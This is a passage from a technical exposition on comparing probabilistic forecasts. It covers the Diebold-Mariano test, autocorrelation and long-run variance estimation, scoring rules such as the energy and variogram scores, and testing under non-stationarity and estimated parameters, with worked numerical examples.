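Forecasts for several periods ahead produce autocorrelated score differences even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. If a three-day forecast comes out every day, consecutive forecasts share two days, and forecasts two days apart share one. Suppose that each forecast's score difference is the sum of three independent daily contributions, each with variance v. The autocovariances are then γ(0) = 3v, γ(1) = 2v and γ(2) = v, so the long-run variance is 3v + 2(2v + v) = 9v. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would use 3v and get a test statistic about 1.7 times as large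 as it should be.

The same calculation shows that including overlapping forecasts may add little or no information. In a 300-day window, the variance of the average difference is 9v/298, or 0.0302v, for the 298 overlapping forecasts and 3v/100, or 0.0300v, for the 100 that do not overlap.

For an optimal forecast h periods ahead, errors are uncorrelated once they are h or more periods apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore originally recommended adding up the sample autocovariances to lag h − 1 and ignoring the rest. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper on a software package for these tests, point out that score differences can stay correlated for longer if the forecasts are suboptimal, the models are wrong or parameter estimation adds dependence.

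Cutting off the sum can also make the estimated variance negative. With h = 2, a sample variance of 1 and a sample autocovariance of −0.6 give 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens often with forecasts several steps ahead and samples of realistic size. A common remedy is to use *Bartlett weights*, which multiply the autocovariance at lag j by 1 − j/M and ignore lags of M or more. The estimate then can't be negative. With M = 2, the example gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

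### Small samples

The cut-off M is called the *bandwidth*. Making it larger leaves out less of the autocorrelation but adds more poorly estimated terms to the sum. The table shows the effect of leaving out autocorrelation for the 50 autocorrelated differences above. It uses the exact autocovariances, so it does not include the noise from estimating them.

| Variance estimate | Multiple of γ(0) | Statistic | 5% threshold |
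|---|---|---|---|
| Lag zero only | 1 | 4.2 | 1.96 |
| Bartlett weights, M = 4 | 2.06 | 3.0 | 1.96 |
| Bartlett weights, M = 10 | 2.60 | 2.6 | 2.57 |
| True long-run variance | 3 | 2.4 | 1.96 |

The higher threshold in the third row comes from *fixed-smoothing* theory. The usual normal threshold treats the estimated variance as if it were exact. Fixed-smoothing methods allow for its noise, which increases with the ratio b = M/n. For Bartlett weights, the 5% threshold is approximately

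1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

An older correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997, keeps the original variance estimate. It multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and takes the threshold from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, this reduces the statistic by about 15%.

The result can depend on the choice of method. Shin and Schor compare the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' consensus forecast of current-quarter output growth with a forecast of no change, using squared errors for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

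| Method | Statistic | 5% threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, small M, normal threshold | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, M = 9, fixed-smoothing threshold | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| t-test on the averages of five blocks of quarters | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

With fixed-smoothing thresholds, the difference is significant only for M = 1, 2 or 3. Shin and Schor recommend following the fixed-smoothing result when the methods disagree, and their simulations support this. The two simulated forecasts had equal expected squared errors, so a 5% test should find a difference in 5% of samples. With 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, the original test found one in 16% of samples, the 1997 correction in 11% and the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test in 5%. A large bandwidth with the normal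 threshold gave 12%, so the method needs the higher threshold too. With 1,000 forecasts, all four rates were between 3.7% and 5%.

For one-step forecasts, the original test performed well even with 75 cases, with a rejection rate of 4.7%. The simple version is therefore probably adequate for daily forecasts one day ahead, unless the score differences are visibly autocorrelated. For quarterly forecasts a year ahead, a result that depends on the normal threshold is not very reliable.

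Some small-sample problems remain even with better variance estimates. Scores for interval forecasts usually penalise the width of the interval and add a large penalty when the outcome falls outside it. In a short record with no such misses, the narrower interval scores better each time by a similar amount, so the estimated variance is small and the test statistic is large. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) reports a simulation with 250 forecasts at the 1% level in which the Diebold-Mariano test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. The paper proves that when the expected number of misses is small, every valid test has almost no chance of detecting which interval is better. The Diebold-Mariano test can still find a significant difference, but that result reflects the widths of the intervals rather than the quality of the forecasts.

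### Forecasts or models?

An evaluator may use the test to find out which forecasts were better as issued, including any errors from estimating the models' parameters, or which model would forecast better if its parameters were known exactly. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes that the test was intended for comparing forecasts, not models.

Suppose that outcomes come from N(0.1, 1). A small model always forecasts N(0, 1), and a large one forecasts N(m, 1), where m is the average of the last R outcomes. The small model's expected logarithmic score is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 worse than that of the true distribution. The large model would match the true distribution if m were exactly 0.1, but m has a variance of 1/R, which makes the model's expected score 1/(2R) worse. With R = 20 this is 0.025, so the small model forecasts better even though its mean is wrong.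 The two are equally good at R = 100, and the large model is better when R is larger.

*Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) develops tests for predictions that depend on estimated parameters. The null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero at the parameters' population values, which the estimates would approach with unlimited data. In the example, this hypothesis is false for every R, and with enough data the test will reject it in favour of the large model.

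Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead keep the effects of estimation in the comparison. They evaluate the *forecasting method*, which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the length of the estimation window. The window must have a fixed maximum length, so that estimation error doesn't disappear as the evaluation continues. This rules out expanding windows but allows Bayesian and other estimators that West's approach excludes.

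Someone choosing between two forecasting services should compare the forecasts as issued, because users receive forecasts with estimation error in them. West's population question is more relevant to a researcher who asks whether interest rates contain any information about future growth. Diebold argues, however, that comparisons using the full sample answer that question more simply and compellingly than those that hold part of it back. Hansen and Timmermann reply that the test would have had limited success if people had used it only for judgemental forecasts such as surveys, because such data are scarce. That scarcity explains why researchers apply the test to models, but it doesn't make the population question easier to answer with a held-out sample.

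Testing at population values creates a problem when one model contains the other. If the true mean in the example were 0 instead of 0.1, both models would forecast N(0, 1) at their population values. Every score difference would be zero, and so would the variance in the denominator of the test statistic. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, deal with such cases by adding a random perturbation to both the numerator and the denominator.

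The actual forecasts still differ, because the larger model estimates a mean that is really zero. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, observe that the noise in this estimate makes the larger model's expected squared error higher even when the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the expected squared error is 1 for the smaller model and 1 + 1/R for the larger one. To adjust for the noise, they subtract the squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. In the example, this squared difference has an expected value of 1/R. A significant result then suggests that the extra variables have predictive value, but the larger model may still forecast worse in practice.

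### Conditional tests

Two forecasts can have equal average scores even when each is predictably better under certain conditions. Suppose that forecast F scores 0.2 worse than G on days after rain and 0.2 better on days after dry weather, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. The average difference is zero, so the ordinary null hypothesis is true. But someone who used G after rain and F after dry weather would do better than with either forecast alone.

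In the working-paper version of *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) test a stricter null hypothesis, that the expected score difference is zero given everything known when the forecasts were made. The evaluator multiplies each difference by variables known in advance, such as whether it rained yesterday, and tests whether all the products average zero. With q variables, the threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts, the null hypothesis rules out autocorrelation, so the ordinary sample variance is enough.

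If the test rejects the hypothesis, the evaluator can regress the score differences on the same variables and use the result to choose a forecast for each new occasion. The test can miss a pattern that the variables don't capture, and irrelevant variables reduce its power. Giacomini and White also applied the test to several methods of forecasting US economic series from 146 monthly variables. Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards preset values, appeared to be the best method for measures of real activity. For prices, they could not distinguish the three main methods from a simple autoregression.

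The strict hypothesis may never hold. Giacomini and White prove that under squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected score, given current information, only if the true conditional mean is exactly halfway between them. The hypothesis requires this in every period. To meet this condition in their simulations, they made the forecasts first and then generated outcomes around the midpoint. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis cannot hold when forecasters use rolling estimation windows.

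The two models above illustrate the objection. They are equally good on average when the true mean is 0.1 and R = 100. But on a day when the large model's estimate is 0.3, its error is twice the small model's, and anyone who knew the true mean could tell in advance that the small model's forecast was better. The objection is weaker against the hypothesis of equal average scores, which can hold with estimated parameters, as it does here. Rejecting the conditional hypothesis is most useful when it leads to a rule that chooses well between the forecasts on later data.

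### How many cases does the test need?

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For an expected score difference δ, a two-sided 5% test has a power of about 80% when

n = (2.8 ω/δ)²

For N(0, 1) against N(0, 4), this gives about 22 independent cases, or 65 with the autocorrelation above. If the wrong forecast's standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 2, the test needs about 1,600 cases, or more than four years of daily forecasts. In one of Shin and Schor's simulations, one forecaster used too short an estimation window. With 75 forecasts per sample, the tests detected the difference in about 5% to 13% of samples, after correction for false alarms. With 1,000 forecasts, most versions detected it in 60% to 80% of samples.

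Power also depends on the score, especially when a forecast covers several quantities at once and describes the dependence between them incorrectly. Ziel and Berk compared three scores for such forecasts:

- The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several quantities: E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖, where ‖·‖ is the distance between two points and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. It is strictly proper.
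- The *variogram score* takes the absolute gap between each pair of observed values, compares it with the gap that the forecast implies, and adds up the squared errors. It is proper but not strictly proper, since adding the same number to every forecast value doesn't change it.
- The *Dawid-Sebastiani score* is log det Σ + (y − μ)′Σ⁻¹(y − μ), where μ and Σ are the forecast's mean vector and covariance matrix. It is proper, and for normal forecasts it is equivalent to the logarithmic score.

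Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that the energy score is poor at detecting wrong correlations, because its average changed by only a few per cent. Ziel and Berk repeated their study with two standard normal quantities, 512 forecasts and 16,384 draws per forecast, and added the Diebold-Mariano test. The table gives the increase in the average score when the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3. It also shows how wrong the forecast had to be for the test statistic to reach about 4 when the true correlation was zero.

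| Score | Increase in average score | Stated correlations with a statistic of about 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5% | −0.5 or below, 0.4 or above |
| Variogram | 25% | −0.5 or below, 0.6 or above |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | 175% | −0.4 or below, 0.4 or above |

The energy score detected wrong correlations almost as well as the Dawid-Sebastiani score, although its percentage changes were much smaller. When the true correlation is 0 and the forecast correlation is 0.4, a direct calculation shows that the expected energy score increases by only 0.5%, compared with 10% for the Dawid-Sebastiani score. Both scores still produced test statistics of about 4 or more.

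The percentages are misleading because they divide the score difference by the correct forecast's score, which consists of entropy. A large entropy makes the percentage small, but it cancels in the score differences that the test uses. For the Dawid-Sebastiani score the percentage is close to meaningless, because the denominator, the correct forecast's expected score, is zero when the true correlation is about 0.93. Ziel and Berk likewise conclude that relative change is not a suitable measure of how well a score separates forecasts.

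In another simulation, they set the true correlation to 0.71 and compared six forecast errors, including wrong means, variances and correlations, that each had the same expected loss in logarithmic score. With 256 forecasts, the average test statistics ranged from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score and from about 3 to 8 for the energy score. The variogram score did not detect errors in the mean. These results suggest that the misprinted standard deviation did not affect their calculations, because theory gives a Dawid-Sebastiani statistic of about 7.8 for a forecast that leaves out the correlation, whereas the misprinted formula would give 0.5.

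### When scores miss errors

Evaluations in machine learning often use far fewer than 256 forecasts. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 kinds of error in simulations with 30 independent evaluation windows. They chose the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test, then measured how often other scores detected it. The table shows some of their results, averaged over forecasts with different numbers of variables. It uses the most favourable number of draws and, where they calculated a score in two ways, the better result.

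| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean too high | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| All means too high | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| All standard deviations too large | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Too little skewness | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Positive correlations left out | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| One component of a mixture left out | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

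A score that can't detect an error would still reach 0.05 through false alarms, so several of these values show almost no ability to detect errors. The CRPS can't detect wrong correlations because it scores each variable separately. The Dawid-Sebastiani score is best at detecting them, but the simulated data in those cases were normal, which suits it, and it fails on mixtures.

More windows would increase the test's power. Under the normal approximation that Marcotte and colleagues use, a test with a power of 0.20 at 30 windows would need about 290 windows to reach a power of 0.80, and one with a power of 0.09 at 30 windows would need about 2,000. These figures assume independent windows, so more would be needed if the windows overlap or are autocorrelated.

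Marcotte and colleagues' results look much worse for the energy score than Ziel and Berk's, but most of the gap may come from evaluating 30 forecasts rather than 256. The errors in Ziel and Berk's second simulation were about as easy for the logarithmic score to detect, per forecast, as those in Marcotte and colleagues' study. The energy score's lowest average test statistic in that simulation was about 3 with 256 forecasts. With 30 it would be about 1, which corresponds to a power of roughly 27%, close to the 25% in the table for missing correlations.

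Marcotte and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which an operator uses forecasts of solar power to decide which plants to run and how much electricity to sell. They fitted a model to real production data, treated that model as the truth and then introduced three errors. The logarithmic score detected all three errors every time.

| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
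|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The CRPS always detected the most expensive error but had no power against the loss of correlations, and the reverse was true of the variogram score.

Marcotte and colleagues reviewed commonly used benchmarks and found that most have between five and seven evaluation windows, each with hundreds or thousands of values to forecast. One electricity dataset contains 5,790 time points, but evaluations typically use only seven windows. With so few windows, a non-significant difference is very weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good. Using more of the existing data for evaluation would often be the easiest improvement, although it leaves less for training the models.

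## What do stationarity and ergodicity contribute, and what can replace them?

The Diebold-Mariano test treats the average score difference from a single record as an estimate of an expected value, and attaches a standard error to it. Three properties of the score differences justify this:

- *Stationarity* gives every score difference the same expected value, δ, so there is one number to estimate.
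- *Ergodicity* makes the average over one long record converge to δ.
- *Limited dependence* means that score differences far apart in time are nearly unrelated. If the autocovariances fade quickly enough, the average is approximately normal, and the evaluator can estimate its variance from the same record.

Ergodicity does not imply limited dependence. Suppose the score differences form a stationary, jointly normal series with mean δ and variance 1, and the correlation between differences k periods apart is 1/√(1 + k). Because this correlation fades to zero, the series is ergodic and its average converges to δ. But the correlations add up to infinity, so the long-run variance is infinite. The standard deviation of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n^¼ instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes sixteen times as many cases rather than four.

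### Score differences, not outcomes

The outcomes can be far from stationary even when the score differences meet all these conditions. Suppose a quantity follows the distribution N(0.1t, 1) on day t, so it rises by 0.1 a day on average. One forecaster states this distribution and another states N(0.1t, 4). The second forecaster's logarithmic score minus the first's is 0.693 − 0.375e², where e is the day's deviation from the trend. This difference does not depend on the trend itself, and the score differences are independent with the same distribution every day.

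The opposite can happen with a series that looks stable. Suppose each value is 0.6 times the previous one plus normal noise with variance 0.64, and that halfway through the record the 0.6 changes to −0.6. The mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1, so histograms of the two halves look alike. One forecaster always issues N(0.6y, 0.64), where y is the previous value, and another always issues N(0, 1). On the expected logarithmic score, the first forecaster is better by 0.22 before the change and worse by 0.90 after it. The average over the whole record favours N(0, 1) by 0.34, which doesn't match the difference in either half.

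Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance, so testing for such breaks does not establish whether performance is stable. Suppose the outcome is βx + e, where x is known in advance, and a forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is β² times the variance of x, plus the variance of e.

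- If β rises from 0 to 0.6 while the variance of e falls from 1 to 0.64, and x has variance 1, the expected error stays at 1. The parameter has changed but the performance has not.
- If β stays at 0.6 and the variance of e at 0.64, but the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the expected error rises from 1 to 2.08.

Rossi gives similar examples for the difference between two forecasts and notes that they also apply to the logarithmic score. It is therefore better to examine the score differences directly, for instance by plotting them over time. Rossi plots inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were too low during the 1970s and then too high for two decades, so many of these errors would cancel in an average over the whole period.

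### When one history favours the worse forecast

If a stationary series is not ergodic, the wrong forecaster can score better even over an infinitely long record. Suppose a single coin toss permanently sets the daily chance of rain at a weather station to either 0.2 or 0.8, and the days are independent after that. One forecaster always states 0.5 and another always states 0.7. The table gives their expected Brier scores.

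| Chance of rain | Always 0.5 | Always 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Before the coin toss | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A single fair coin toss sets the chance of rain at 0.8 or 0.2 for every day that follows, and given the toss, the days are independent. Before the toss, every day has a 50% chance of rain, and the joint distribution is the same whichever day the record starts on, so the series is stationary. It is not ergodic, and the correlation between rain on any two days is 0.36, however far apart they are. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always states 0.7 has an expected score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 of one who always states 0.5. But in the half of histories where the chance of rain is 0.8, the first forecaster's long-run average is 0.17, which is better than the second's by 0.08.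 In those histories, a longer record makes the evaluator more certain that the first forecaster is better.

An evaluator can't detect this problem from the record, because a wet history looks exactly like a series of independent days with a fixed 80% chance of rain, which is ergodic. They would need other evidence, such as records from many stations that each had their own coin toss.

The Diebold-Mariano test can also reject a true null hypothesis almost every time in this setting. Suppose one forecaster always states 0.3 and the other always states 0.7. Both have an expected score of 0.29, so the null hypothesis is true. But in any one history, one of them is better by 0.24 a day on average, and the standard deviation of the score difference is 0.32. After 50 days, the test statistic is typically about 5.3 in absolute value, and it grows in proportion to √n.

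Whether that rejection is a mistake depends on where the forecast will be used. Someone who needs a forecast for this station should choose the forecaster who does better there. The expected score before the toss matters to someone choosing a forecaster for a new station. In practice, both people would do better with a forecaster who learns from the record, since stating 0.8 in the wet history gives an expected score of 0.16.

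### Parameters estimated once

The same failure occurs in ordinary forecast evaluation. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the test statistic diverges with probability 1. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, gives the details.

The outcomes are independent and normal with mean μ and variance 1. One forecast is always zero. The other is the average of the first R outcomes, calculated once and never updated. The expected squared error is 1 + μ² for the zero forecast and 1 + 1/R for the average. These errors are equal if μ = 1/√R, which is 0.2 when R = 25.

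Once the first R outcomes are in, however, the estimate m is fixed. From then on, the expected squared error of the zero forecast minus that of the estimated forecast is

μ² − (m − μ)²

If the first 25 outcomes average 0.1, the estimated forecast is better by 0.03 in every later period, and if they average 0.5, it is worse by 0.05. The estimate is within 0.2 of the true mean in about 68% of histories, and in those the estimated forecast is better in every later period. In the rest it is worse in every later period, and the gap is larger on average.

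The score differences are weakly stationary, but their autocovariance is 2/R² at every lag. For R = 25, this is only about 1% of the variance of a single score difference, but it doesn't shrink at longer lags. The variance of the average is therefore about twice what independence would imply after 100 forecasts, and about eleven times after 1,000. Adding more lags to the variance estimate doesn't help, because sample autocovariances measure variation around the sample average, which already contains the permanent part of the difference.

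In McCracken's simulations with a fixed estimation window, the test rejected a true hypothesis much more often than 5% of the time in every case, and the rejection rate generally rose with the number of forecasts. These results contradict Giacomini and White's view that a fixed window meets their conditions, and Diebold's claim that weak stationarity of the score differences is enough. McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misapplied a lemma about series whose dependence fades over time. Under the lemma, dependence also fades in any function of a fixed number of recent values of such a series. But a forecast from a model estimated once depends on the first R values, which move further into the past every period.

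The counterexample matters most to someone judging a method. For a user who will keep forecasting 0.1, the conclusion that 0.1 beats zero is correct and useful. It is wrong only when applied to the method of averaging 25 outcomes, because a different 25 would have produced a different forecast.

### Rolling and expanding windows

With a rolling window of R observations, old outcomes drop out of the estimate, so no estimation error lasts for ever. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so the score differences are correlated up to R − 1 periods apart, even for one-step forecasts. Estimating the long-run variance accurately can therefore require many lags. In McCracken's simulations of one-step forecasts, the 5% test with a rolling window rejected a true hypothesis in 3% to 7% of samples, or up to 9% with only 25 forecasts. Its power against the simulated alternatives was usually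 below 20%, except in the largest samples.

With an expanding window, the expected score difference changes as the estimates improve, which is probably why Ziel and Berk reject such windows. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.1, the small model always forecasts a mean of zero and the large one estimates the mean from R outcomes. The large model's expected logarithmic score minus the small model's is 1/(2R) − 0.005. If the window expands from R = 20, the difference starts at 0.020, reaches zero at R = 100 and then approaches −0.005.

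Which model is better then depends on how many forecasts are evaluated. Over the first 100 forecasts, the small model is better by an average of 0.004. Over the first 480, the large model is better by an average of 0.002. The ranking would reverse even without sampling error. The table compares the three kinds of window when the outcomes themselves are stationary and ergodic.

| Estimation window | Expected score difference | Where the average settles in one long record |
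|---|---|---|
| Fixed, first R outcomes | Constant | A value that depends on the first R outcomes |
| Rolling, last R outcomes | Constant | The expected difference for a window of length R |
| Expanding | Changes as the estimates improve | The difference if the parameters were known exactly |

Ziel and Berk's rule makes the standard test easier to justify, but the test may then evaluate a method the forecaster doesn't intend to use. A forecaster who intends to use all past data should know how well that approach works, and a rolling window of 20 outcomes doesn't show this. McCracken's working paper mentions one test for this purpose, which Clark and McCracken developed in 2015. It tests whether accuracy is equal on average over the evaluation period and works with both rolling and expanding windows.

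Discounting old data is a compromise. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) includes methods that keep every past observation but weight it by λᵏ when it is k periods old. With λ = 0.98, the weights never add up to more than 50, so the precision of the estimates soon stops improving. The forecasts then behave much like those from a rolling window, but without the sudden changes a rolling window can produce when it drops an old observation.

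A changing expected difference can also make the Diebold-Mariano test reject too rarely. In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the test's false alarm rate then tends to zero as the sample grows, and that its power can fall. This happens because movements in the mean look like autocorrelation and inflate the usual variance estimate.

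Suppose independent score differences have standard deviation 1, and their expected value is −0.5 in the first half of a long record and 0.5 in the second. The two forecasts are equally good on average, and the correct long-run variance is 1. With Bartlett weights and M = 10, the estimated variance is about 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% then has an actual rate of about 0.02%.

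For this situation, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu propose a modified statistic, and Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, estimates how the mean and variance of the score differences change over time and then uses these estimates to rank the models.

### Comparing the forecasts in the record

An evaluator can avoid assuming a common expected value by asking only about the forecasts in the record. In each period, the score difference has an expected value given the past and the true probability for that period. The target is Δₙ, the average of these expected values over the n periods. Unlike δ, Δₙ can change with n and differ from one history to another.

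The observed score difference minus its conditional expected value has a mean of zero whatever happened before, like the gain from a fair bet. Statisticians call a series of such terms *martingale differences*. They are uncorrelated even if the outcomes depend on each other and the true probabilities keep changing, so their average shrinks towards zero as long as they do not become too variable.

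Lai and colleagues use this to derive confidence intervals for yes-or-no events. Let pᵢ be the true probability of the event, and let aᵢ be the score difference if the event occurs minus the score difference if it does not. The variance of a score difference around its conditional expected value is aᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If s² is the average of these variances, then for large n

√n (d̄ − Δₙ)/s

is approximately standard normal, where d̄ is the average score difference. The theorem requires s to converge to a positive constant that is the same in every history. It does not require the outcomes or forecasts to be stationary.

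The probabilities pᵢ are unknown, but pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never more than ¼, and substituting ¼ gives a cautious interval. In the example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, the difference in Brier scores is −0.16 on wet days and 0.24 on dry ones, so aᵢ is −0.4 and s is at most 0.2. If 80 of the first 100 days are wet, the average difference is −0.08 and the cautious 95% interval is −0.08 ± 0.039. In a wet history Δₙ is exactly −0.08, so the interval is centred on the correct value. It does not estimate the average difference of 0.04 that someone would expect before the coin toss.

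The method also works with expanding windows, because it does not depend on how the forecasters made their forecasts. But the argument requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made, so it does not apply directly to overlapping forecasts several periods ahead. Where it applies, it seems preferable to assuming stationarity, as long as the question is about past forecasts.

Waghmare and Ziegel point to *Modeling and scoring dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, by Modeste, Dombry and Fougères (2023), which gives another justification for comparing average scores without stationarity. That justification covers only the comparison of averages, so an evaluator still needs a way to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

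### Checking the scores after every outcome

The intervals from Lai and colleagues are approximate and require the number of forecasts to be fixed in advance. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) removes both restrictions for yes-or-no events by using e-values, the kind of bets that Arnold and colleagues use to test calibration. The null hypothesis is that in every period, given the information available at the time, one forecast's expected score is at least as good as its rival's.

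For any two different forecasts, there is a probability κ at which their expected scores are equal. For the Brier score, it is the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the bettor thinks that the event has probability π, on the rival's side of κ, the bet pays

- π/κ if the event occurs, and
- (1 − π)/(1 − κ) if it does not.

For example, the forecasts 0.5 and 0.7 are equally good when the chance of rain is 0.6. A bet against 0.5 with π = 0.8 pays 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on a wet day and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 on a dry one. The expected payout is at most 1 as long as the chance of rain is 0.6 or less. In a wet history, where the chance is 0.8, the bettor's capital typically passes 20 after about 33 days, which is the threshold for rejection at the 5% level.

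This guarantee holds in samples of any size and requires no assumption about the process behind the outcomes. It also holds if the evaluator stops at any time. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, common tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% had actual rates of up to 15% when the evaluator could stop early. E-values have less power than tests with a fixed sample size, although both led to the same conclusions in Henzi and Ziegel's case study of rain forecasts.

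The hypothesis is very strict, however. It claims that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every period, so it is false even if the other is better only on Sundays. Rejecting it therefore shows only that the rival was better some of the time. Henzi and Ziegel recommend the test mainly for comparing a new method with an established one, where being better some of the time is a minimal requirement for the new method. An evaluator can also restrict the hypothesis to conditions known in advance, such as Sundays or days after rain.

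Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test whether one forecaster is better on average up to the present. They construct a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each period. With probability at least 95%, every interval contains the average Δₜ for its period. The main results require bounded scores, such as the Brier score, but do not assume stationarity, ergodicity or a particular kind of dependence. The paper also gives approximate methods for unbounded scores.

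A simple confidence sequence uses only the range of the score differences. If the two possible values in each period are never more than 2c apart, the interval after t periods is

d̄ ± c √[(t + r) log((t + r)/(0.0025r))] / t

where 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate, and r is a positive number that the evaluator chooses in advance to make the intervals narrowest around a certain time. In the rain example, c is 0.2. With r = 12, the interval after 100 days is −0.08 ± 0.061, compared with ±0.039 for the interval that is valid only on a date chosen in advance. The evaluator thus pays for the freedom to look every day with an interval about one and a half times as wide. The main method that Choe and Ramdas propose also adapts to how variable the score differences turn out to be.

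They apply it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the win probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. From about the 10,000th game on, the confidence sequence showed that Vegas had the better average Brier score. The number of games this took suggests that the difference was small. The result is about the average over all games up to each date, so FiveThirtyEight may still have been better in some seasons.

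### Comparing parts of the record

A long average may be valid and still hide a change that matters to the user. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, propose a *fluctuation test*, which compares forecasts within a moving window of m periods. For each position of the window, the evaluator calculates

Fₜ = (sum of the m score differences) / (σ̂√m)

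where σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance. The evaluator plots Fₜ over time and rejects the null hypothesis if it crosses an upper or lower boundary. The hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero in every period, so a rejection can mean either that one forecast was always better or that the advantage changed hands. The plot helps to distinguish the two.

The boundary has to be higher than the usual 1.96 because the statistic is computed at many window positions and could cross it by chance at any of them. If the window covers a fifth of the record, five non-overlapping windows with independent scores would already need a boundary of 2.57, and including the overlapping positions between them raises it further.

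This test still needs some stability, because the cumulative sum of the score differences has to behave like a random walk in large samples, with a long-run variance that converges, and the window has to cover a fixed share of the record. Giacomini and Rossi also allow parameters estimated once on a fixed window, but they rely on Giacomini and White for this, so McCracken's counterexample seems to rule out that case here as well.

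If the evaluator suspects a single change, a more specialised test has more power. For a record of n score differences, it combines two quantities:

A = (sum of all differences)² / (σ̂²n)

B(t) = [sum up to t − (t/n) × sum of all]² / [σ̂²n(t/n)(1 − t/n)]

A is large if one forecast is better overall, and B(t) is large if the average difference before period t is unlike the average after it. The evaluator calculates A + B(t) for every t in the middle 70% of the record and rejects equal performance at the 5% level if the maximum exceeds 9.83. The date with the largest B(t) is then the estimated time of the change.

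Suppose that 200 score differences average −0.2 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, and that σ̂ is 0.5. The overall average is zero, so A and the Diebold-Mariano statistic are both zero. But B(100) is 32, well above the threshold. With a window of 40 periods, the fluctuation statistic would typically be only about 2.5 in absolute value within each half, so that test could easily miss the change. The fluctuation test's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess what kind of change took place. The published version, *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010), also includes a test for a single reversal.

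The way an analyst prepares the data can produce an apparent change. Giacomini and Rossi compared how well a theory-based economic model and purely statistical models fitted European data from 1970 to 2004. When they removed a trend estimated from the whole sample, the theoretical model's relative fit improved greatly from the early 1990s onward. When they estimated the trend separately within each moving window, this advantage disappeared.

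Local windows can also help evaluate models that aren't meant to predict individual days. Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir (2017), in *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity*, use them for regional climate models, which simulate the climate's general behaviour. They take the simulated values from a window around each day as the forecast distribution and score that day's observation against it. Pooling all the output would mix seasons and ignore climate change, while comparing single days would ignore the model's uncertainty.

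A short window is more likely to be roughly stationary, but it gives a poor estimate of the distribution. Erhardt and colleagues use an algorithm that divides the observations into segments of at least 11 days with different means or variances, and base the windows on these segments. The results depend on the choice of window, so local stationarity is still an assumption, although it is usually much easier to believe than stationarity over several decades.

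### Choosing a forecast for the next period

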